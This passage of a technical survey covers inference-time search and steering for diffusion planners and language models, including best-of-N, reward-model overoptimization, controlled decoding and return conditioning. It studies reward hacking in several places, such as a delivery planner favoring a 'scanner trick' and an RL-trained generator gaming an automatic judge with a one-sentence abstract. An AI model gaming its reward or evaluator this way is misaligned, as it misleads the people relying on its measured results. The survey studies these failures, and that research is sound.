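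With FLUX.1 and compute equal to generating 96 images per prompt, random search raised the overall grade given by a separate multimodal model from 84.3 to 88.2. Local search reached 87.3 and path search 86.8. All three searches ranked images by the average of three scoring functions. Searching with only one of these functions shifted the images toward that function's bias. For example, searching for a high aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but slightly lowered the match between image and prompt. It also lowered accuracy in five of six categories on a benchmark of prompts with several objects. On ImageNet, random search reduced the variety of the images. Local search and path search reduced it less because they stay near their starting points.

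A sampler that adds fresh noise at every step has far more paths to search. Four candidate noises at each of 18 steps give 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion, possible paths. Ramesh and Mardani (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search*, first apply Monte Carlo tree search, which follows many paths to the end. Its computation grows with the square of the number of steps, and it considers only the candidates drawn at the start. Their second method needs less computation because it treats each step as a separate choice. It proposes several noises, most of them near the current best and a few drawn afresh, and predicts the finished image from each in a single network pass. After several rounds, it keeps the best noise and moves to the next step. In their tests on images, this method matched or outperformed the tree search.

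As with a quantilizer, selecting at every step weakens the cap on how much more likely selection can make an output. A sampler that picks the best of four fresh noises at each of 18 steps can make an output up to 4¹⁸ times as likely as it would be without selection. The same number of network passes could produce about four complete samples, and picking the best of those can make an output at most four times as likely.

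| Method | Extra computation | Needs gradients | Largest factor for any plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward guidance | One gradient per denoising step | Yes | No general limit |
| Best-of-N | N complete plans | No | N |
| Best of k fresh noises at each of T steps | k network passes per step | No | kᵀ |
| Local search around the best noise | One complete plan per candidate | No | No general limit |

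The cap also limits what best-of-N can find. If the prior produces a suitable plan once in 10,000 draws, best-of-N needs about 6,900 draws for an even chance of seeing one. Gradient guidance might reach such a plan in a single run if the gradient points in the right direction.

### Combining search with gradients

Several planners therefore use both sampling and gradients. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats denoising as a tree and explores it in two standard ways. In breadth-first search, the planner denoises many plans in parallel, rates a prediction of each finished plan along the way, and creates more branches from the better ones. In depth-first search, it follows one plan until the rating falls below a threshold, then adds noise to back up and tries again. Hard cases fall below the threshold more often, so they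 automatically get more computation. On image prompts, depth-first search did better than best-of-N with as little as half the computation.

For two very large mazes, the scoring function measured how far a route cut into the walls. Unguided sampling rarely solved the longest route, which ran between opposite corners. Adding gradient steps, each with a little noise to keep the plan near the data, made success possible, and adding tree search as well raised the success rate above 90% in both mazes. A good score did not guarantee success, since a route can avoid the walls and still not reach the goal.

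Gradients are least useful when the reward has several peaks or when the requirement is a rule, such as passing a certain point at least once. Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, designed a planner for these cases that needs no training beyond the diffusion model:

1. Generate a batch of parent plans that repel one another, so that they spread out. The repulsion acts only on parts of the state that the reward ignores, such as joint angles when the reward concerns the position of a block.
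2. Choose a random point in each parent, keep the plan up to there, and add some noise to the rest.
3. Denoise the rest again in a few steps, this time following the gradient of the reward.
4. Execute the plan with the highest rating among all the parents and children.

In one task, an agent has to pick up gold on its way through a maze, and plans are judged by how close they come to the gold. The planner takes its gradient from a substitute, the sum of the distances to the gold over the whole route, and uses the real criterion only to choose the final plan. In another task, a robot arm stacks blocks under a reward that has a wide, low peak and a narrow, high one.

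| Task | Diffuser with reward gradient | Several plans with selection | Tree-guided planner | Tree-guided, no repulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold in a maze, one task | 6.8 | 21.1 | 43.7 | 40.1 |
| Gold in a maze, several tasks | 8.8 | 44.9 | 72.4 | 70.4 |
| Blocks with two peaks | 31.1 | 35.7 | 66.8 | 66.6 |

The planner does nearly as well without the repulsion, so most of its gain over selection comes from the second stage. The children start from plausible plans rather than pure noise, so the gradient only has to improve a route that already works. The advantage was much smaller in a version of AntMaze with several goals, where the planner found 66.1% of the goals and selection found 61.3%. Jeon and colleagues' method solves tasks that a single guided run fails, but it still depends on a substitute reward with a useful gradient.

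### When more samples make plans worse

Selection has its own form of Goodhart's law. For the four plans, the average true return peaks at about 2.4 when N is 9 or 10. It then falls to 0.4 at N = 50 and −1.7 at N = 100, while the measured return keeps rising and reaches 7.8.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and selected texts with the imitations. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward gained by best-of-N closely followed

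d · (α − β · d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because the divergence grows only as log N, the decline is slow. If the peak comes at 4 nats, or about 150 samples, using up the whole gain would take 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. Larger reward models reached higher peaks.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item. Beyond the best setting, which they call the hacking threshold, the true reward falls while the measured reward still rises. Their main theorem is that, as the number of samples N increases, the true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once.

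As stated, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose the true return is 1 for the top 1% of plans by measured return, 0 for the next 9%, 1 for the next 40%, and 0 for the bottom half. The average true return is then 0.41 at N = 1, 0.63 at N = 3, 0.30 at N = 20 and 0.63 at N = 100, so it rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the measured reward rises, as it does for the delivery robot. Without that condition, a developer who stops increasing N at the first decline may miss a second rise.

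Khalaf and colleagues recommend hedging, which means optimizing less strongly for a measure that may be wrong. Soft best-of-N draws N samples and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × measured reward). This helps less when an exploit's measured reward is far above the rest. With λ = 0.5, a planner that has D among its ten draws still picks it almost 90% of the time.

A variant called best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the one with the highest reward. No output becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as under the original sampler, and μ + 1 is also the average number of draws. If measured rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the original sampler exceeds that of the exponential tilt with the same average reward by at most 0.007 nats. Replacing each reward with its quantile makes the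 rewards uniform, but best-of-Poisson then approximates an exponential tilt based on the quantile rather than the original reward.

An algorithm called HedgeTune finds the threshold using outputs for which the developer has both the measured and the true reward. In experiments, hedging gave a better balance between true reward and distance from the original model than standard best-of-N. To use HedgeTune for the delivery robot, someone would have to count the parcels that actually arrive for a sample of plans. That sample would need to include the scanner trick, which appears in only one unguided plan in a hundred.

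Another defense is to guide samples with one scoring function and select among them with a different one. Zhang and colleagues steered an unconditional image model toward a class with the gradient of one classifier, selected the results with a second, and measured accuracy with a third. With eight samples, accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 35.8% when one classifier did both the steering and the selecting. Four samples with two classifiers did slightly better than eight with one. An image that exploits the first classifier's errors won't necessarily get a high rating from the second, but using two classifiers offers no protection against errors they share.

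Optimizing the starting noise carries more risk than selecting it. *MIRA* (2025), a paper on text-to-image models, reports that noise optimization produces high-reward images that drift from the prompt, and that penalizing unusual noise does not prevent this. It instead penalizes an estimate of the images' KL divergence. Ki and colleagues' noise penalty applied to a whole distribution, whereas a penalty on a single noise vector depends only on whether that vector looks ordinary. An optimizer can find ordinary-looking vectors that random sampling would almost never produce.

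### Training a model to do the selecting

Best-of-N pays for its N samples every time it produces a plan. A conditioned model can instead pay once, during training. In most cases conditioning on a return does not produce a tilt, but Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, found a condition that does. Let φ(x) be a list of features of an example x, scaled so that its length is always 1. During training, the model receives a noisy version of the features,

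z = τ · φ(x) + √τ · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and τ sets the precision. The density of z given x is proportional to exp(−|z − τφ(x)|² / 2τ). Since the length of φ(x) is fixed, the only part of this that depends on x is exp(z · φ(x)). By Bayes' rule, a model conditioned on z = a therefore samples from

p(x) · exp(a · φ(x))

This is the exponential tilt for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features, and the user can choose the weights a after training.

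The test used a model that generates molecules one symbol at a time, so the probability of each output could be calculated. At moderate strengths, the conditioned model changed the requested property by 50% to 54% as much as the exact tilt would have, and its KL divergence from the tilt was a little over half that of the unconditioned model. It still did better than models conditioned directly on a property's value, which diverged further from the original model to reach the same average.

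At all but the weakest settings, best-of-N gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence than the conditioned model, but used N times the compute. It needed a median of 8 samples to match the conditioned model's change in the property at a medium strength, and 58 at the highest strength. The conditioned model probably did worse partly because each vector a points in a direction unlike that of any z in its training, so the model has to extrapolate even for weak tilts.

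The same idea worked better for images. Karczewski and colleagues trained a diffusion model to generate an image together with its features and tilted it toward a higher aesthetic score. With a moderate tilt, one sample matched the best of 16 in both the score and a measure of realism, in a sixteenth of the computing time. At equal scores, its images also got higher ratings from two other aesthetic models not used for steering, so the gain did not come only from exploiting errors in one predictor. Following the reward's gradient during sampling took 12 times as long for similar realism. A method that repeatedly resamples a group of partly denoised images took 15 to 17 times as long but produced more realistic images. With stronger tilts, all three aesthetic scores kept rising while realism declined.

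## Steering language models during decoding

As with a planner, the user of a language model wants a finished result with some property, such as a polite reply, but the model chooses one token at a time and can't take a token back. Judging the finished text comes too late to influence those choices. Best-of-N solves this by generating N complete texts and keeping the best one. Other methods act during decoding, the process of choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. They change those probabilities, usually without retraining the model.

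### From whole texts to single tokens

Let a be the desired property and x₁, …, xᵢ the tokens up to and including a candidate for the next one. Bayes' rule gives

P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) · P(a | x₁ … xᵢ)

The language model supplies the first factor on the right. The second is the chance that the finished text will have the property, given how it begins. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) trained a small classifier to predict this chance. They trained it on every beginning of each labeled text, paired with the label of the complete text.

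If the predictor is perfect, the rule samples exactly from the texts that have the property. Each step divides by P(a | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) to make the probabilities add up to one, and the previous step multiplied by this same quantity. These terms cancel when the steps are multiplied together, leaving P(a | whole text) / P(a), the factor by which Bayes' rule reweights the complete text.

Suppose a model writes two-word restaurant reviews. It begins with "Food" or "Service" equally often. "Food" is always followed by "okay", which half of readers consider positive. "Service" is followed equally often by "great", which 90% consider positive, and "awful", which 10% do. Both first words have a 50% chance of leading to a positive review, so the predictor scores them equally.

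| Review | Prior | w = 1, both methods | w = 3, token by token | w = 3, tilt over whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food okay | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Service great | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.499 | 0.74 |
| Service awful | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

At w = 1, the token-by-token rule matches Bayes' rule for whole texts, but cubing the predictor at each token (w = 3) breaks the match. The token-by-token rule still gives both first words equal weight, 0.5³, whereas tilting whole texts gives "Service" more weight because it may lead to "great". The correct weight for a first word is the average of the cubed predictor values for its possible endings, which is 0.365 for "Service" and 0.125 for "Food". This average is again the Doob h-function, and FUDGE's predictor is the special case w = 1.

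Yang and Klein point out that multiplying the predictor's log-probabilities by a constant departs from Bayes' rule, and they mostly avoid it. They make an exception for topic control, where N words define a topic. They take the predicted chance that each word will appear and raise it to the power 4/N, because a text can be on topic without using every word.

In one test, Yang and Klein's method had to complete a rhyming couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet in the right meter and end the sentence there. Separate predictors handled meter, rhyme and sentence ending, and the method added their log-probabilities. It succeeded 44% of the time, while a model fine-tuned on the task succeeded 21% of the time and unsteered GPT-2 never did. Shakespeare's own lines passed the automatic check only 45% of the time, mostly because the check was narrow. The method needs only the language model's output probabilities,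 but the predictors have to rate each candidate token, so Yang and Klein considered only the 200 most likely.

### Gradients, classifiers and pairs of models

*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) introduced PPLM, an earlier method that uses gradients, as Diffuser does. It aims at p(x) · p(a | x) without retraining the language model. A classifier takes the model's internal activations as input, and at each token PPLM changes those activations in the direction that makes the property more likely. This requires access to the activations and up to ten updates per token. The classifier also scores the text only up to the next token, not how it might end. In Yang and Klein's topic test, human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's. FUDGE produced all 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours.

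Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, made the classifier cheaper by building it from a language model. They trained a small model to write text with or without the property, depending on a code at the start. If the two kinds of text are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(a | x₁ … xᵢ) = P⁺(x₁ … xᵢ) / (P⁺(x₁ … xᵢ) + P⁻(x₁ … xᵢ))

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the model's probabilities under the two codes. Two passes through the small model cover every possible next token, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each of the 20,000 or more tokens in the vocabulary. The comparison also cancels what the two kinds of text have in common. A model trained on movie reviews gives words like "cinematic" a high probability under both codes, so GeDi doesn't turn every text into a movie review.

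GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token with a large version of GPT-2, compared with 0.060 for the unsteered model and 3.1 for PPLM. But GeDi doesn't sample from the exact conditional distribution, because it raises the classifier's probability to a power above 1 and divides the log-probabilities by the length of the text so far.

DExperts, which Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, introduced, omits the classifier altogether. It uses one model fine-tuned on desirable text, the expert, and another fine-tuned on undesirable text, the anti-expert. The next token follows

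P(xᵢ) · [P⁺(xᵢ) / P⁻(xᵢ)]^α

where each probability depends on the text so far and α sets the strength. If the two models were exact conditional versions of the base model, this ratio would be proportional to the odds of the property, P(a)/(1 − P(a)), rather than its probability. The difference matters when the property is already likely. Between a token that leads to a 90% chance of success and one that leads to 99%, FUDGE favors the second by a factor of 1.1. DExperts favors it by a factor of 11 at α = 1 and 121 at α = 2, the value used for toxicity.

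In the toxicity test, each model generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts (1,000 for PPLM, because it takes more compute). The table shows the share of prompts with at least one continuation that an automatic classifier judged toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger language model, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
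|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi even when its anti-expert was trained on only about 650 toxic comments. It also worked on a version of GPT-3 that returned only its 100 most likely tokens. Steering against the prompt was harder. For prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, DExperts produced a positive continuation 36% of the time, and PPLM 9%.

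### Value functions and blocks of text

A reward model rates a text on a scale instead of deciding whether it has a property. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, therefore trained a value function V, which predicts the average reward of the finished text if the base model writes the rest. The next token follows

P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) · exp(λ · V(x₁ … xᵢ))

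They prove that this rule is optimal for an objective that applies the KL penalty to each token separately. The rule uses the average of r, whereas the tilt over whole texts uses the average of exp(λr). Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 5, while another leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability. V is 5 for both, so the token-by-token rule weights them equally. With λ = 1, the tilt over whole texts weights the second opening about 74 times as heavily as the first. The token-by-token rule therefore gives less weight to openings with a small chance of a very high reward, which may be an advantage when such rewards are errors.

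Mudgal and colleagues also used V to choose between longer pieces of text. The model writes K versions of the next block of M tokens, keeps the one with the highest V, and continues from there. When the reward was the length of the reply, this method with K = 6 did about as well as choosing the best of 50 complete replies. The user also sees the first block before the model has finished the rest. But selection can make each block up to K times more likely, and these limits multiply across blocks, as they do across denoising steps. With K = 6, a four-block reply can become at most 6⁴, or 1,296, times more likely, compared with 50 times when choosing the best of 50 complete replies.

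The results were weaker when the reward was a learned score for helpfulness and harmlessness. Token-by-token steering barely improved on the alternatives, and block selection helped substantially but did not perform as well as best-of-N. One reason may be that the value function matched human preferences between finished replies only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model used to train it.

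The value function can be used with different base models and combined with other rewards without retraining. Steering toward helpfulness and harmlessness also made replies longer. A length penalty prevented this, but then fewer replies beat the base model's.

### Keeping many partial texts

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, use a method that can correct an imperfect predictor. The target is the base distribution multiplied by a function φ of the whole text, such as a classifier's probability or an exponential of the reward. A learned function ψ, called a twist, estimates the average of φ over the ways a partial text might continue. Sampling proceeds as follows:

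1. Start K texts in parallel.
2. Add a token to each, drawn from the base model or from the base model multiplied by ψ.
3. Give each text a weight equal to the ratio of its new ψ to its old one, corrected for how the token was drawn.
4. Draw K texts from this group in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones are copied and poor ones disappear.
5. Repeat until the texts are complete, using the true φ instead of ψ in the last weights.

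The last step makes the result approach the target as K grows, even if ψ is wrong. In the restaurant example with w = 3, suppose the sampler uses the cubed predictor as its twist. Half the texts begin with "Food" and half with "Service", as in the token-by-token method. After the sampler adds the second word, the "Food" texts get a weight of 0.125/0.125 = 1 and the "Service" texts 0.365/0.125 = 2.92. Resampling therefore gives "Service" a share of 2.92/3.92, or 74%, which matches the tilted target.

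In one test, a small model trained on children's stories had to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Developers search for such rare outputs to find a model's weaknesses. Drawing complete stories from the base model until one qualified could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Weighting a set of complete stories usually found no qualifying stories, while resampling partial ones eventually came close to the target distribution. Using the twist to choose tokens required far fewer texts, and resampling then made no noticeable difference, so most of the benefit in this test came from a good twist.

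Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each method's single samples were from the target, using D(sampler ‖ target) in nats. They compared twists with models fine-tuned for the target by PPO or by distributional policy gradient (DPG), which minimizes D(target ‖ sampler). The infilling task was to write 15 tokens that lead into a given ending.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
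|---|---|---|---|
| Twist, contrastive training | 1.11 | 0.55 | 23.9 |
| Twist, FUDGE training | 3.24 | 1.01 | 60.9 |
| PPO | 0.98 | 1.04 | 19.4 |
| DPG | 1.09 | 0.72 | 13.3 |

The two twists have the same ideal form, so the gap between them comes from how the networks learned it. Contrastive training, which compares samples from the target with samples from the current approximation, was clearly better. Fine-tuning was still more accurate for infilling, where DPG could learn from exact samples of the target.

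Some newer language models can be steered without scoring a text from its beginning alone. The models in *Flow Map Language Models* (February 2026) turn noise into a whole text at once, as a diffusion planner does with a plan. A reward model steers generation by scoring an estimate of the finished text, so it can be trained on ordinary text. According to separate classifiers, the results had the requested topic, sentiment, grammaticality or safety even with only two generation steps.

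### A common test in 2026

The papers that introduced these methods used different prompts and classifiers. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) ran 12 systems on the same four sets of prompts and averaged the results of three classifiers. Fluency is the average log-probability per token after subtracting the log-probability expected from word frequency alone, so higher is better.

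| System | Correct sentiment | Correct topic | Fluency (sentiment) | Seconds per text (sentiment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% | 12.0 | 0.35 |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | 11.5 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, prompt only | 90.7% | 55.6% | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 12.9 | 37.4 |
| DExperts | 50.4% | – | 11.9 | 0.19 |

Prior CTG learns the condition during training by fine-tuning prefix vectors placed before the text. PPLM's topic score is inflated because it covers only science and technology, the easiest of the four topics. GeDi's sentiment success rate was 97.6% under one classifier and 81.0% under another, a difference large enough to change its rank.

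In the most striking result, DExperts fell from a reported 95.4% to 50.5% on one set of prompts. With two equally common targets, a system with no steering would score 50%. Multi CTG also performed at chance, scoring 50.1% for two sentiments, 24.9% for four topics and 12.5% for both together. The requested property probably never reached either system in the test, especially since human raters in the original study found that DExperts changed sentiment strongly. Lorandi and Belz instead take gaps like DExperts' as evidence that published results may misrepresent what systems can do.

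All 12 systems date from 2023 or earlier, so the finding that specialized methods beat prompting is weak evidence about current models. The study also used no human raters and did not measure reward hacking, so a system could score well by using words that the classifiers associate with a topic.

*ACTG-ARL* (2025) shows how easily this can happen. It uses reinforcement learning to make a conditional text generator follow its instructions more closely. When asked for a scientific abstract with certain features, the trained model produced one very short sentence that mentioned them all. The automatic judge gave this sentence 8 out of 8 because it checked each feature separately and didn't check whether the text was a proper abstract.

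*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses this weakness to find a reward model's errors. It uses the reward model to steer decoding toward good responses with low ratings and bad responses with high ones, which can then help correct the reward model. Steering by the reward alone may produce incoherent text, so the method also favors tokens with high probability under the language model. Fluent text can still be rated incorrectly, so fluency does not rule out reward hacking.

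### Training on rated text

A language model can also learn to follow a condition during training, as a Decision Transformer does. CTRL, a 2019 language model, learned from texts that began with a code for their source or type. Liu and colleagues prompted it for positive text with its code for reviews and a rating of 5.0. It continued neutral prompts positively 62% of the time, compared with 94% for DExperts. CTRL had learned ratings from Amazon reviews, and the link between rating and tone did not carry over well to other kinds of text.

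*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) puts a "good" marker before each sentence or line of training data that a reward function rates at or above a threshold t, and a "bad" marker before the rest. To generate text, the user supplies the "good" marker. The model still learns from the bad text, which a filter would remove. The robot models π\*0.6 and π0.7 use the same idea.

If the model learns perfectly, this is equivalent to conditioning each sentence on meeting a threshold. If 95% of the possible next sentences count as good, none becomes more than about 1.05 times as likely, and the model mainly stops producing the worst 5%. A higher threshold is stricter but leaves fewer good examples, and it changes the balance between following preferences and general ability.

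Models trained with the markers lost some general ability. The paper suggests this happened because ordinary text has no markers and so differs from their training data. Leaving some training sentences unmarked probably reduces this problem. Adding the markers to an already trained model also caused a noticeable drop in ability and alignment during the first 100 million tokens of further training.

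### Steiner's case for conditioning on ratings

Charlie Steiner argues that conditioning language models on human ratings is better than reinforcement learning from human feedback. In Steiner's proposal, developers put a rating before each text, train the model to predict the next token, and then prompt it with a high rating. The model learns the full variety of highly rated text. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model to steer each text toward a high reward, which removes any variety that would lower the reward.

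Suppose a question has eleven equally common answers, ten rated 9 and one rated 10. Conditioning on a rating of at least 9 gives each answer a probability of 9%. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty leads to the exponential tilt, which gives the top answer a probability of 21% when λ = 1 and more than 99.9% when λ = 10. Steiner's contrast is therefore strongest when the KL penalty is weak. Variety is useful when a person wants to look through several suggestions, or when the desired text is easier to recognize than to describe.

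The second advantage is milder optimization. If an answer is rated 10 instead of 9 because it flatters the raters, strong optimization will select it almost every time. Asking for a rating that people regularly achieve works more like a quantilizer and exploits the raters less. As with any quantilizer, this protection fails if most answers rated 9 are flattering too.

The output also can't be more varied than the labeled data. Krause and colleagues warn that a code can make texts for different prompts resemble the source it stands for. In Lorandi and Belz's topic test, only 4% of the word pairs in CTRL's output were distinct, compared with 36% for PPLM. But Liu and colleagues had found CTRL about as varied as unsteered GPT-2 among 25 continuations of the same prompt. These results are compatible if CTRL writes varied continuations of one prompt but similar ones across prompts, although different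 sampling settings could also explain the gap.

Steiner argues that learning the whole distribution of rated text is harder than learning to earn a high reward, so conditioning tends to perform worse, although Decision Transformers have been fairly competitive. Conditioning also exploits the raters to some extent, and more so as the requested rating becomes more extreme. Marks proposes retraining on the agent's own episodes so that no single round needs an extreme request, but Steiner doubts that this solves the problem, because the policies with the highest ratings may be bad whichever method finds them.

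Steiner is also less confident about agents that act in the world, where a variety of typical behaviors seems less valuable than in text. Steiner expects progress on the methods' shared problems to come from feedback on how a model should generalize. Such feedback would suit reinforcement learning better, because a conditioned model is meant to reproduce the process that generated its training data, and using the feedback means departing from that process.

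## Whether a conditioned generator is a search that can be retargeted

A user can change the target given as input to a route search or to a conditioned or guided generator. Whether this redirects the generator as effectively as it redirects the search depends on what counts as search and on what the generator has learned.

John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any goal from a fairly broad class and returns a plan, regardless of how it works internally. He rejects the common picture of search as generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone with a full calendar who is planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour, because time is the tightest constraint, and then picks whichever store is nearby. Similarly, a route search from Los Angeles to Seattle solves smaller problems, such as how to reach Sacramento,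 by running the same procedure with a different goal. Such a search therefore has to be retargetable, meaning that a new goal input redirects it.

Efficient search also needs heuristics, which are shortcuts that indicate where to look first. Ignoring some of a problem's constraints often produces a good heuristic. For example, if a maze had no walls, the shortest route would be a straight line, so a search of the real maze can first try the directions that reduce the straight-line distance to the destination. This heuristic works for most destinations. Wentworth expects heuristics in general to depend more on the environment than on the goal, which would let one set serve many goals.

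### The case for counting guided generators

By this definition, guided generators seem to qualify:

1. A process that takes in any goal from a wide class and returns a plan that achieves it is a general-purpose search.
2. A guided generator receives its target as a separate input.
3. Changing this input changes the plans as the new target requires.
4. One trained generator serves a wide class of targets.
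5. So a guided generator is a general-purpose search, and a user can retarget it.

The second premise is true of both conditioning and guidance. Whether the third is true depends on training, since some Decision Transformers barely respond to the requested return.

The fourth premise fails for return conditioning. The delivery robot's user can ask for two parcels or four but not for quiet driving, even if the data contain quiet drives, because no label marked them as quiet in training. Yang and Zhang's simulated robot could run at chosen speeds only because faster running brought a higher return, so each speed corresponded to a return. Return conditioning can't select a target that the return doesn't determine, such as a particular gait.

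Reward guidance accepts a much wider class of targets, and Diffuser handled new ones without retraining. But the prior limits how far a new target can change the plans. Under an exponential tilt, a rare plan becomes more probable than a common one only if λ times its advantage in reward exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of their prior probabilities. Suppose every node in a graph has three exits. If the recorded walkers chose exits uniformly at random, each five-step route has a prior probability of 1/243, and any advantage in reward makes a new route more probable than the others. If they instead had a usual exit at each node and took each of the other two only 1% of the time, a route that avoids the usual exit at every step has a prior probability of one in ten billion. To become more probable than the usual route, it needs a reward advantage that exceeds about 23 when multiplied by λ.

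A prior therefore combines knowledge of how the environment responds, which is something like Wentworth's reusable heuristics, with the habits of whoever produced the data. Those habits may suit only one goal. Diffuser's maze data consisted of trips between random places, which is close to the best case for retargeting.

### Four hard cases

For the 20-node graph, a lookup table with 380 entries could list the best next step for every pair of start and goal nodes. It would give a perfect route to any goal node without searching. Oliver Sourbut raised a similar problem in the comments on Wentworth's post, where he said the definition seems to count solving least-squares problems by matrix inversion as search. Sourbut would reserve "search" for algorithms that propose and weigh options.

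Reading "a wide class" strictly also excludes the table. If a goal can be any set of nodes to visit, there are about a million goals, and the table needs separate entries for each. A search still needs only the list of edges. It also keeps working when someone removes an edge and updates the list, whereas the table has to be rebuilt. A conditioned network is between the two. It compresses its examples and can fill in some missing entries, but only experiments can establish which ones.

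A thermostat also has a target that anyone can change, but few people would call it a planner. It resembles a return-conditioned model in that its target is a single number and it keeps correcting for what has happened so far, much as the Decision Transformer subtracts each reward from the return still to be earned. *On Goal-Models* (2026), an essay on how to represent the goals of intelligent agents, describes a rocket locked on a target that checks whether it is on course and adjusts, without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. The essay suggests that this kind of control works best close to the goal. A high-school student who wants to run a large company is far from the goal, and first has to choose between plans according to how likely they are to succeed.

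The third case is a goal with no example in the data. A route search doesn't need a record of anyone reaching the goal, but a return-conditioned generator asked for seven parcels can only interpolate between examples in its data, even if a robot could easily combine a four-parcel trip with a three-parcel one.

A maximizer and a conditioned generator also handle a request for a low return differently. A maximizer needs a new scoring function, such as minus the distance between a plan's return and the requested one. A conditioned generator accepts the request directly, but it imitates how recorded episodes failed. Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, trained a small model in a grid world where hitting a wall or a moving obstacle ends the episode with a reward of −1. When Bloom requested −1, the model stopped avoiding obstacles but still avoided walls. Nothing in a search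 for a return of −1 would favor avoiding walls, which are easier to hit because they don't move.

### Point by point against a scoring function

The table compares the three ways of setting a target, assuming that each works as intended.

| | Return condition | Reward guidance | Scoring function with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target rank all plans? | No, it only separates plans that fit from plans that don't | Yes, but the prior also affects the choice | Yes |
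| How does it depend on the data? | Training labels give the number its meaning | The data determine which plans are likely | Only through learned parts, such as a world model |
| What does more computation bring? | More plans from the same distribution | More plans, or a closer match to the intended tilt | A plan with a higher value |
| What happens outside the data? | The result depends on interpolation | The prior and the gradient may both be unreliable | Every plan still gets a value, which may be wrong |
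| Can a user read off and replace the target? | The number, but not its meaning | Yes | Yes |

Exact conditioning on delivering 4 parcels excludes a plan that delivers 3, just as it excludes one that delivers none. *On Goal-Models* argues that some human goals are similar. An architect can picture the perfect cathedral in detail and still be unable to say how far any other cathedral falls short of it. The essay calls such goals "local but deep", in contrast to utility functions, which can evaluate almost any state of the world but usually by simple features.

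The amount of computation matters most when the measure is flawed. A search with more time is more likely to find plan D, the scanner trick. Doubling a conditioned planner's time doubles the number of plans it draws but doesn't change the share of them that are D. Adding best-of-N selection removes this difference because it puts a scoring function back into the planner.

### What the generator assumes about its later choices

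A route search values a junction by the best route onward, while a conditioned generator values it by how the recorded walkers usually fared from there. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, illustrate the difference with a mountain race. A runner chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail, and each trail then forks. On the ridge, one branch leads to certain success and the other into a chasm. Both forest branches are slower and succeed with probability 3/4.

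If the prior picks every branch at random, the ridge succeeds half the time and the forest three quarters of the time. A policy conditioned on success therefore takes the ridge with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75), or 40%. But this policy conditions on success again at the fork, so it would never enter the chasm and would always succeed on the ridge. The 40% doesn't account for this. A more accurate model of the data doesn't help, since 40% is the exact conditional probability.

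Karwowski and Douglas call this mismatch incoherence. If the first choice accounts for the policy's own later choices, the runner takes the ridge 4/7 of the time (57%). This policy is coherent but still not optimal. Repeating the conditioning for ten rounds, with each policy serving as the next prior, raises the figure to 90%. Karwowski and Douglas prove that in deterministic environments this retraining is equivalent to lowering a temperature, which strengthens the tilt. The equivalence does not hold when transitions are random.

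A commenter on *On Goal-Models* notes that fixing the problem completely amounts to searching the tree of possible trajectories. A Decision Transformer alone doesn't do this search, and a user can't always get an estimate from it of how likely it is to reach the goal.

### Whether the distinction collapses

One objection is that conditioning is already a kind of maximization. If E is the requested fact, the conditional distribution p(τ | E) is the only distribution π that maximizes

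(average of log p(E | τ) under π) − D(π ‖ p)

This is the KL-regularized problem from earlier, with the log-likelihood of E as the reward and a penalty strength of 1. As Karwowski and Douglas discuss, one can also include the prior in the reward by adding the log-probability of each action. On this view, a conditioned generator is a maximizer with an unfamiliar utility function.

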